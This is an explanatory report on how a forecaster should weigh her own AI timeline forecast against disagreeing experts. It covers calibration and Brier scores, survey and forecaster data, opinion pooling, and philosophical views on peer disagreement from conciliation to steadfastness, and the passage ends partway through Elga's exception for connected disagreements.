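# Can you tell whether your own forecast is right when the experts around you disagree about timelines?

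## What it means for a timeline forecast to be correct, and how far apart the experts are

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is a probability distribution over the date of an event, usually the arrival of AI with a stated level of ability. A timeline is short if most of the probability falls in the next few years, and long if most of it falls decades away. As of late 2026, serious forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, so anyone who holds one disagrees with many informed people and has to decide what that disagreement shows.

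Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an AI system able to do any desk job as well as a top professional will arrive by the end of 2028. Nine colleagues, who have read the same papers and used the same models, each give about 10%. She is an outlier, meaning that her distribution lies far from those of most comparably informed people. Each colleague is her epistemic peer if, setting aside the disagreement itself, the two of them seem about equally likely to judge the question correctly. Her 60% may be her independent impression, which is what she would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, or her all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what the other nine think.

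People who ask whether a forecaster is right can mean at least three things. Her forecast is accurate if the event happens when she expected it. She is calibrated if, over many forecasts, events she gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Her forecast is well founded if the evidence available when she made it justified the number. An accurate forecast can still be poorly founded, since she could have taken her number from a misread chart and the event could still happen when she expected it.

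People usually check a forecast for accuracy, but a single probability gives them little to check. Suppose another forecaster says there is a 30% chance that the system will arrive in time. He is claiming that events with this much evidence behind them happen about three times in ten, which is consistent with either outcome. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by a single outcome. If the system arrives in time, critics will say he was wrong to think it unlikely, and if it doesn't, his friends will say he was right, but both will be reading too much into the outcome.

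One outcome can still rank two forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the system arrives, the 30% forecast scores 0.49 and the 60% forecast scores 0.16. Someone who had said 100% would score a perfect 0, but that wouldn't make their certainty reasonable.

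Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. With ten forecasts at 30%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see between one and five of the events happen about 92% of the time, so ten forecasts hardly distinguish her from a mediocre one. With a hundred, the count will usually fall between 21 and 39. Very capable AI can arrive only once, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. A forecaster's record on other questions may help, but only if skill on those questions carries over to AI timelines.

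Whether a forecast is well founded depends on the evidence available to the forecaster at the time. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group that writes AI scenarios and updates its timelines every few months, published model-based forecasts. Even its most aggressive member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. On 5 November the research group METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported on the pace of progress inside the AI company Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's estimates as implying a speedup of that size. The report doesn't make the August forecast badly founded, because it didn't exist yet. But the forecast may have been badly founded anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that forecasters should have updated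 their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace.

Experts also have access to different evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then redacted the most important evidence from their report. Someone who has seen the redacted evidence could reasonably make a different timeline forecast from someone who hasn't.

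### Who the experts are

The nine colleagues are "informed", but people who forecast AI are informed about rather different things.

AI researchers are the largest group surveyed about AI timelines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts collected for the organisation AI Impacts in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Most such researchers know a subfield well but have no particular training in forecasting.

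Staff of AI companies see unreleased systems, and their employers gain if investors believe the technology is near. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in an interview that there was a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026).

Economists know more about how technologies spread through firms. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports on a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, groups them with computer scientists and technologists as "experts". The institute also surveys superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. It published the dates both groups most recently forecast in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

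Metaculus, a public forecasting site, takes predictions from anyone who signs up. About 1,800 people have answered its best-known AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which the user Anthony posted in 2020. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, suspects in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* that these people are unusually interested in AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord and the blogger Scott Alexander, whose forecasts other people quote, have each published a full distribution. Alexander's is in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers the later dates of its member Eli Lifland to Kokotajlo's, partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons". His forecast is therefore an all-things-considered view, and counting it as a separate opinion partly double-counts Lifland's.

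The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has recorded forecasts from several such people. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave his in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel gives his own date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

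Whether our forecaster counts as an outlier depends on which experts she is compared with. Her 60% would surprise few people at the AI Futures Project but would be extreme on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Mother Jones found that even among nonprofits that worry about AI catastrophe, the usual view is that the extreme risks are a few years away, and people who say they are months away are outliers.

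The table gives the most recent date found for each forecaster, with the event that the date refers to.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, same assumption |
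| Christiano, to Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, absent any slowing down |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expects it by 2030 |
| Erdil, to Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
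| Metaculus, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki | March 2026 | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and further tests, some involving robotics | September 2032 |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
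| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065, if it happens before 2100 |
| Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues | October 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues | October 2023 | All occupations become fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

### Gaps that come from the definition of the event

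The forecasts in the last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues say this is because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability, though the explanation may be simpler.

The survey asked when machines would be able to do each occupation, and a machine that beats humans at every possible task could presumably do every job. Much of the 69-year gap therefore looks like an effect of wording on people who had not worked out a date beforehand. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

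Other definitions differ because they describe different events. The AI Futures Project alone uses at least three milestones. The earliest is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Later ones include a superhuman researcher and a system that beats top experts at virtually everything. Alexander gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Someone who shares all his beliefs could therefore answer "2034" or "the 2040s", depending on which event they were asked about.

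The Metaculus question's definition of general AI is both too strict and too loose. A copy of the question on the betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, keeps the requirement that a single unified system pass every test. As 80,000 Hours point out, a system that already does remote jobs well could fail the robotics part. They also note that the definition doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

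Under a loose enough definition, the forecast event may already have happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. AGI already exists according to 22.3% of respondents, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the answers show that "when will we have AGI?" no longer refers to a single future event.

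### Mode, median and interval

A timeline forecast spreads probability over many dates, and forecasters quote different points on that distribution. The mode is the most probable single year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. An 80% interval runs from the year by which the event has a 10% chance of arriving to the year by which it has a 90% chance. In most timelines, a long tail of late dates puts the median after the mode, sometimes by years. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

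The forecast behind *AI 2027* is an example of the mode, or most likely year, being confused with the median. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved later, though the team still considered 2027 close to the most likely single year. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the group's own clarification, major newspapers then compared the old mode with a newer median and reported a larger shift to later dates than had taken place.

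Ord also concludes that forecasts with distant medians can overlap widely. His median of 2038 is eight years later than Kokotajlo's was, but the years from about 2029 to 2050 fall inside both men's 80% intervals. As a simple model of such overlap, suppose that one forecaster's median is 4 years away and another's is 12, and that both distributions are log-normal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale of years) with a standard deviation of 1.2. Their 80% intervals run from about 1 to 19 years and from about 3 to 56 years, and the two distributions share roughly 65% of their probability. An event in year seven would fall inside both intervals, so neither forecaster could fairly accuse the other of a blunder. Ord uses this overlap as part of his argument that most people should hold broad timelines.

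### Conditions

Some forecasts apply only if something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050, for example, applies only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the conditional probabilities gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two separate questions. The AI researchers surveyed likewise forecast what would happen "if science continues undisrupted".

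The forecasts from November 2026 mostly assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose our forecaster's 60% makes that assumption, and she also sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would cut the probability to 10%. Her unconditional figure is then about 43%. If her colleagues' 10% already allows for a slowdown, part of the gap between them disappears once she states her assumption. And if governments do impose a pause, her 60% forecast can't be tested.

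### What remains

Even after such corrections, some people disagree about how likely the same event is by the same date. Patel asked Kokotajlo and Erdil how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing rise in AI ability, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%.

Erdil attributed most of the difference to disagreement about the software-only singularity. This is the hypothesis that AI systems will find ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of data more efficiently, and that the improved systems will then find further improvements, with the loop continuing through many orders of magnitude before it stops. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to be highly confident in such a loop. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies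 will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate a lot once they do.

Experts can also agree about the measurements and still disagree about timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people with long timelines may not expect slower gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of progress towards human-level AI. The piece identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. More test results of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement.

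Sarma and colleagues also report, more generally, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Our forecaster and her colleagues disagree especially sharply. The odds implied by her 60% are 13.5 times those implied by their 10%. By comparison, Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four and Kokotajlo's figure is better than even, so their odds differ by a factor of a little over four.

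## The view that an outlier should move towards the other experts

Conciliation is the view that someone who disagrees with epistemic peers should move her credence, or degree of belief, towards theirs. For our forecaster, that would mean lowering her 60% forecast by more than half. Nine people who read the same papers arrived at 10%, and a conciliator counts that as evidence that she may have misread the papers, even though she has learned nothing new about chips or software.

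### The argument from symmetry

The best-known example comes from the philosopher David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends split a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20% tip. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times before, and when their answers differed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

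Forecasting involves more judgement than arithmetic does, so Christensen adds a second case. Two meteorologists study the same data with the same models, and their past forecasts have equally good Brier scores. One gives a 55% chance of rain tomorrow and the other gives 45%. He thinks it is obvious that each should move towards the other's forecast.

The meteorologist at 55% might reply that the data support 55%, so his colleague must have made the mistake, but she could say the same about him. To break the deadlock, Christensen asks what each would have said beforehand about who was more likely to be wrong if they disagreed. Both would have said they were equally likely to be wrong. Each now finds their own reasoning convincing, but each knew in advance that they would.

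The forecaster can ask herself the same question. Suppose ten similar people study the evidence, and one ends up at 60% while the other nine end up at 10%. If she would have said, before reading any of the evidence, that the one had probably gone wrong, she has no obvious reason to change her answer when she finds out that she is the one.

The philosopher Adam Elga (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Reflection and Disagreement*, where he defends what he calls the equal weight view. On this view, when an adviser disagrees with you, you should give yourself the same chance of being right as you would have given yourself in such a disagreement before you thought the question through or heard the adviser's answer. You may take the circumstances into account. For example, if you already knew that your adviser thinks badly in hot weather, you can favour your own answer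 on a hot day.

Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races by eye and consider themselves equally good at it. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about 70 of them and be almost certain that she is the better judge, even though nobody has told her who won any of the races. Elga thinks this would be absurd even if she really had judged the races better. Under this argument, she can favour her own answer if she has an independent reason to, but not just because it is hers.

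Christensen thinks an outlier can't justify standing firm just by saying that both sides may be reasonable. He considers two doctors who agree on all the facts about a seriously ill patient. One gives 65% to a simpler diagnosis, and the other gives 65% to a rival diagnosis that fits the data slightly better. They weigh simplicity and fit differently, much as two AI forecasters might differ over how far to trust a trend line. If the simpler diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment, Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports his colleague's estimate just as well as his own. He thinks the doctor should either conclude that she has weighed the evidence badly or move his estimate towards hers.

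Elga also accepts that if 99 people whom you count as peers have judged a question independently, your own careful thought should count for only a hundredth of the total. Suppose ten people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a two-in-three chance of being right, and both answers start out equally likely. If they split nine to one, the nine are 256 times as likely to be right as the one. But AI forecasters rarely judge independently, so her nine colleagues may provide far less evidence than nine independent opinions would.

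Gregory Lewis turned this reasoning into a general policy in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. On almost any question, he recommends adopting something like the weighted consensus of the people best placed to judge it. You would give your own opinion as much weight as the opinion of a stranger with your qualifications. Under this policy, our forecaster could still tell her colleagues that her independent impression is 60%, but she shouldn't bet at those odds.

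### Aumann's agreement theorem

Conciliators often appeal to a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information, and both update by Bayes' rule. Suppose also that their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Aumann showed that the two numbers must then be equal, even if the two people have quite different private information.

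Forecasters can reach agreement by exchanging their numbers. For example, two forecasters each start at 50% that an AI system will arrive on time, and each privately runs a test. A favourable result is three times as likely if the system will arrive on time as if it won't, and an unfavourable result is three times as likely if it won't. The tests are independent given the outcome. A favourable result moves a forecaster to 75%, and an unfavourable one moves a forecaster to 25%. If they announce 75% and 25%, each can work out what the other saw. The two results cancel, so both return to 50%.

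If both had announced 75%, though, both should have moved to 90%, because two favourable results multiply the odds by nine. Averaging would have left them at 75%. The theorem is about people who can infer each other's evidence from the forecasts they announce, and it doesn't support averaging in itself.

Real disputes about timelines don't meet its assumptions. Kokotajlo and Erdil appear to start from different views of how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips, so they may not share a prior. Forecasts aren't common knowledge either, because forecasters publish numbers at different times, for different events, and after deferring to one another to varying degrees. Someone who hears that a METR researcher has shortened her timeline can't work out from the new date what she saw at Anthropic. Forecasters also can't be sure that everyone else is updating correctly.

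The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson thought these failures excuse less disagreement than they seem to. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), they reviewed the work that followed Aumann's and concluded that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. They attributed most actual disagreement to random influences on belief, combined with each person's prior belief that they reason better than others. People object when others favour themselves this way, so Cowen and Hanson concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest, though the dishonesty may be self-deception.

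The charge applies to both sides. If our forecaster moves to 15% and her colleagues stay at 10%, they are also ignoring a peer, although they would need to move much less than she did.

### From equal weight to a number

Equal weight doesn't by itself determine which probability she should adopt. Elga says his view isn't in general a rule for averaging, partly because you might treat the same person as a peer on one subject and not on another. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) found in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* that the most obvious mathematical versions are untenable for a Bayesian. In practice, forecasters who combine opinions mostly choose between two kinds of average.

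A linear pool is the ordinary mean of the probabilities. If one expert forecasts 60% and nine forecast 10%, the linear pool is 15%.

The alternative is to average log odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 60% is odds of 1.5 and 10% is odds of about 0.11. Their natural logarithms are 0.41 and −2.20. With one forecast at 60% and nine at 10%, the mean log odds is about −1.94, which converts back to odds of 0.144 and a probability of about 13%.

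The results differ because the two methods measure distance differently. In probability, her forecast is 50 points above the others, and a tenth of that gap is five points. Her odds are 13.5 times theirs, and a tenth of that gap on a logarithmic scale changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. The two results are close here, but they can differ widely when someone is nearly certain.

| One forecast | Nine forecasts | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
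|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 15% | 13% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 19% | 22% |

A single forecast of exactly 0% or 100% would set the log-odds pool to that value, whatever the other experts said. Anyone who uses this method has to trust that people who state extreme probabilities mean them.

The linear pool is the right choice if she thinks that one of the ten has the correct probability but she has no idea which. Each then has a one-in-ten chance of being that person, and the 15% follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The linear pool also keeps timelines consistent, because the pooled chance of arrival by 2035 always equals the pooled chance by 2028 plus the pooled chance for the years between. If she pools log odds separately for each period and then rescales the results to add up to 100%, her answer can depend on how she divided the timeline into periods.

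Log odds are more natural if each forecast summarizes evidence, because evidence multiplies odds. Suppose all ten forecasters see a new result that is three times as likely if the system will arrive in time as if it won't. With log odds, they reach 30% whether they pool or update first. With the linear pool, they get 35% if they pool first and 31% if they update first. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, raises a related problem for Elga, which is that the result can depend on whether you give equal weight before or after updating on other evidence.

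Whom our forecaster counts as a peer matters far more than the difference between 15% and 13%. If she added ten people from the AI Futures Project who all shared her 60%, the linear pool would rise from 15% to 37.5%.

### Broad timelines

Toby Ord (2026) argues that forecasters should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution over the date of transformative AI, his term for the event he forecasts in the earlier table. He makes this argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March.

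Ord's main reason is close to Elga's. Someone with a narrow range of dates must think that any peer outside it is very unlikely to see things more clearly, though Ord says that this happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. Ord adds that many of the experts already have broad distributions. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord thinks that mixing their three overlapping distributions would be a reasonable choice.

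Ord thinks the experts who disagree clearly aren't ignoring the evidence. Within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five, and since 2023 Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's earlier. If the disagreement lasted only because some experts ignored the evidence, it would be a poor reason for anyone else to be uncertain. But people who respond to evidence and still disagree probably lack decisive evidence, as Ord's argument requires. His observation that many experts already have broad distributions is weaker support, since they could all be wrong about how much they know.

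In an August interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord kept his median of 2038. According to Wiblin's summary, though, he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Our forecaster could widen her distribution or shift its centre. Suppose her timeline is log-normal, with a median about 1.6 years away and an 80% interval from seven months to 4.6 years. That implies a 60% probability of arrival within two years, or roughly by the end of 2028. If she keeps the median and doubles the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, her 80% interval runs from about ten weeks to nearly thirteen years, but the probability of arrival within two years falls only to 55%. However much she widens the distribution, that probability stays above 50% as long as her median comes before the deadline.

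The same widening changes her colleagues' forecasts more. If their timelines have the same shape as hers, with a median 5.6 years away, doubling the spread raises their 10% to 26%. So humility about the date doesn't automatically favour later dates. To get from 60% to 15% without changing the spread, she would have to move her median from 1.6 years away to about 4.6.

Ord argues only for a broader distribution, but adopting his would also move her forecast towards those of her nine colleagues. His 80% interval starts three years after the essay, so he gives only a 10% chance of arrival by about March 2029. That is close to her colleagues' estimates, though his event is more demanding than the one she is forecasting. Someone who accepts his case for breadth could still have a much earlier median, as Kokotajlo does.

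### Whether conciliation undermines itself

Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, and that its supporters have peers who reject it. If a conciliator should move towards her peers on every subject, she should presumably become less of a conciliator. It would be awkward for our forecaster to give up her 60% because of a principle that she should doubt by its own standard.

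Elga came to think that this objection succeeds against conciliation about everything, as he argues in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (Elga, 2010), a chapter of *Disagreement* (Feldman and Warfield, 2010). He imagines the editors of *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that rates appliances, telling readers to buy only toaster X and also to follow a rival magazine whose editors recommend only toaster Y. Nobody could follow both pieces of advice. Elga argues that a basic method of forming beliefs is likewise incoherent if it ever directs its user to switch to a competing method.

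Elga defends a partly conciliatory view, on which people should give ground on most subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement. He argues that this exception isn't arbitrary, although it looks like special pleading. He compares it to a consumer magazine that rates other consumer magazines as well as toasters. Its editors can't consistently recommend a toaster while calling a contrary recommendation better, so they aren't being arbitrary if they always rate their own magazine first. Elga argues that any fundamental method needs the same exemption.

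The reply shows that our forecaster can coherently conciliate about AI while holding firm about conciliation itself, but it doesn't give her a reason to conciliate. Elga acknowledges that someone who never conciliates with anyone also avoids the problem, and more simply. The argument for conciliating still has to come from the restaurant and horse race examples.

Christensen told the magazine 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in conciliation than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, but he suspects that he is still a bit more confident than conciliation itself allows.

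A forecaster who seriously doubts that she should conciliate may still end up well below her original forecast. Suppose our forecaster gives a 60% chance to the view that she should move to 15%, and a 40% chance to the view that she should stay at 60%. If she averages the two forecasts using those weights, she gets 33%. This is a crude way to handle uncertainty about how to reason, and Elga might not accept it.

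Elga also argues that a conciliator doesn't have to keep giving way to people who never change their minds. Suppose she moves to 15% and her colleagues stay at 10%. If she already knew that they were stubborn, hearing them repeat their number gives her no new information. She should therefore count their forecast only once, rather than treat the remaining gap as a new disagreement and keep moving until she reaches 10%.

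### When the outlier is the one who knows

A more practical worry is that averaging gives too little weight to evidence that only one forecaster has seen. Suppose all ten forecasters began at 10%. Our forecaster then saw a result that is 13.5 times as likely if the system will arrive by the end of 2028 as it would be otherwise, and updated to 60%. The other nine would also be at 60% if they had seen it, but the average is only 15%.

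Elga's version of conciliation already allows for this. He imagines someone who defers completely to a weather forecaster's judgement but has been secretly seeding the clouds for rain. The forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%. The cloud-seeder should ask what probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her number or average it with his own. A METR researcher who saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted could likewise ask what other forecasters would think if they had seen it. An outlier who is free to share her evidence can show it to her colleagues and see whether they change their forecasts.

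In the harder case, which started this report, everyone has read the same papers. Our forecaster may still believe she is the informed one because she thinks she understood them better. Christensen allows for this too, within limits. If his friend had said that each share of the restaurant bill was $450, more than the whole bill, he could have kept his answer of $43 with almost no hesitation. He has checked his answer against the total, and his friend almost certainly hasn't. This justifies keeping his answer because he can judge the check very reliable without relying on the particular sum in dispute. Our forecaster would need something similar, such as evidence that her colleagues had misread a chart or forgotten to count a whole class of models. Feeling sure of her argument isn't enough, since a colleague may feel just as sure of his.

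She might also question whether there are any experts to move towards. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in about 2021 that no job or credential made anyone an expert on when transformative AI would arrive. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky compared relying on AI researchers alone to asking solar energy companies to forecast climate change. He also warned that people who always wait for a robust consensus will never be among the first to notice something important. There are many more forecasters now, but they still haven't reached a consensus.

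That is a good argument for acting early but a weaker one for keeping 60%. She can believe 15% and still think that chance is worth preparing for, and if nobody is an expert on timelines, she isn't one either.

How far she should move towards her colleagues depends on how likely she is to be right. Suppose that either her 60% or their 10% is the correct reading of the evidence. If there is a one-in-ten chance that hers is correct, her forecast should be 15%, the same as the linear pool. If the chance is even, it should be 35%. To stay as high as 50%, she would have to be 80% sure that she has read the evidence correctly and all nine of them have misread it.

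## The view that one may keep a minority forecast one has good reasons for

On the steadfast view, our forecaster may keep her 60% if it is the correct response to the evidence, even though nine peers disagree. Defenders accept that she can't favour her forecast merely because it is hers. They think conciliators ignore the more important question of how strongly the papers and test results really support an early date.

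### Kelly's right-reasons argument

The philosopher Thomas Kelly replied to the argument from symmetry in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He grants that two peers start out equal, since they know the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. But if one then judges the evidence well and the other badly, he argues, they differ in a way that matters, and anyone who insists that they are still equal has assumed what the conciliator needs to prove.

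Kelly compares peers to equally skilled chess players, one of whom can win a game decisively without being the better player. Similarly, the forecaster can reasonably keep her forecast if she weighed the evidence better than her colleagues did on this occasion. She doesn't have to claim that she is cleverer than they are or will do better next time. But if she didn't weigh the evidence better, her forecast was already unreasonable before she heard what they thought.

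Kelly also argues that the number of people who disagree with you can depend on accidents unrelated to the truth. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side of a debate, the arguments for that side would be as good as before. Suppose a funding cut had pushed half of the people with long timelines into other fields. The average forecast would be earlier, but nobody would have learned anything about AI. Kelly concludes that we should worry about the strength of the reasons for dissent, whether or not anyone actually dissents.

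This is a good objection to counting how many experts hold each view in a field where people choose whether to take part. Actual disagreement can still provide evidence that imaginary disagreement can't. Our forecaster could always have imagined someone at 10%, but she didn't know that nine competent people would arrive at that number after reading what she had read.

Kelly's third argument is that giving weight to a peer's opinion may count the same evidence twice. An insurance company charges teenagers more because teenagers as a group drive recklessly. If it could observe how recklessly a particular teenager drives, it would learn nothing more from his age. Likewise, once our forecaster has examined everything behind a colleague's 10% forecast, the forecast itself may add nothing. Kelly doesn't consider this argument decisive, and the comparison makes it look stronger than it is. The insurer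 observes the driving directly, but our forecaster has only her own reading of the evidence, and her colleagues' disagreement is a reason to doubt that reading.

### The total evidence view

Kelly later gave up part of this position. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011, shortened from a 2010 essay), he imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone in her study. The proof is sound and she knows why it works. She shows it to her colleagues separately, so that they don't influence each other, and they all tell her it is unsound. Kelly thinks she should no longer be practically certain, because her colleagues' verdicts are evidence even though they are misleading.

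He calls such verdicts higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether she has responded correctly to the first-order evidence (here, the proof). He compares her to someone who reasons flawlessly while drunk, but who should trust that reasoning less if she knows she is drunk.

Kelly still rejects the equal weight view. Suppose one forecaster is at 80% and another is at 20%, and the evidence they share supports 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, but they should also do so if the evidence supports 80%, so the evidence no longer makes a difference once they have compared forecasts. Kelly finds a related case even stranger. Two peers misread evidence that supports 30% and reach 70% and 90%. The equal weight view implies that 80% is now the reasonable forecast for both of them.

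On Kelly's total evidence view, both the first-order evidence and the fact of disagreement count. Since the evidence supported 20%, the forecasters at 80% and 20% should both end up somewhere between 20% and 50%. Kelly gives no formula for how far to move, because he thinks the answer varies from case to case. Someone with a genuine proof can stay confident when a colleague doubts it. If a friend claims that each share of a restaurant bill is more than the whole bill, his opinion should count for almost nothing. But if enough peers independently disagree with someone, their opinions can outweigh almost any argument.

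Expert opinions are much stronger evidence when the experts formed them independently. Kelly borrows the example of a generation of philosophers who mostly accepted a certain distinction if they had trained at Oxford and mostly rejected it if they had trained at Harvard. Many of them presumably believed what their teachers believed, so a hundred such opinions provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

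The total evidence view gives our forecaster only limited grounds for keeping her forecast, because her evidence consists of trends that may not continue and is far from a proof. Kelly himself says that anyone in a minority of one should be less confident. Unless her colleagues have mostly copied one another, she should probably move her forecast a long way towards theirs, even if she read the papers correctly.

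Some philosophers think she should move further. In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Stewart Cohen argues that giving equal weight is one way of respecting the total evidence. He thinks that even someone whose credence is the one the evidence supports should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own. He is more tentative about someone who has misread the evidence.

Another of Kelly's replies might justify keeping one's forecast when the disagreement is small. He thinks that conciliators need the uniqueness thesis, the claim that any body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence rational. If a range of forecasts can be reasonable, someone at 60% and someone at 55% could each accept that the other is reasonable, and neither would have to move. Christensen used his example of the two doctors to argue against holding firm in such cases. Even if Kelly is right, it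 is hard to believe that the same papers make both 60% and 10% reasonable.

### Elga's exception for connected disagreements

Although Elga defends equal weight, he allows an exception that may cover some disputes about AI. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it. However intelligent and well informed Beth may be, she isn't Ann's peer on this question in Elga's sense.

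Elga argues that Ann can't treat the whole cluster of questions as a single disagreement and ask who is more likely to be right about it, because that question has no answer. To answer it, she would have to set aside so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth left. Similarly, you can say what you would think of the singer Jennifer Lopez if you set aside everything you have read about her in the tabloids, but not if you set aside your belief that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on it. Ann therefore has no independent basis for calling Beth a peer, and the equal weight view doesn't determine how far she should move.

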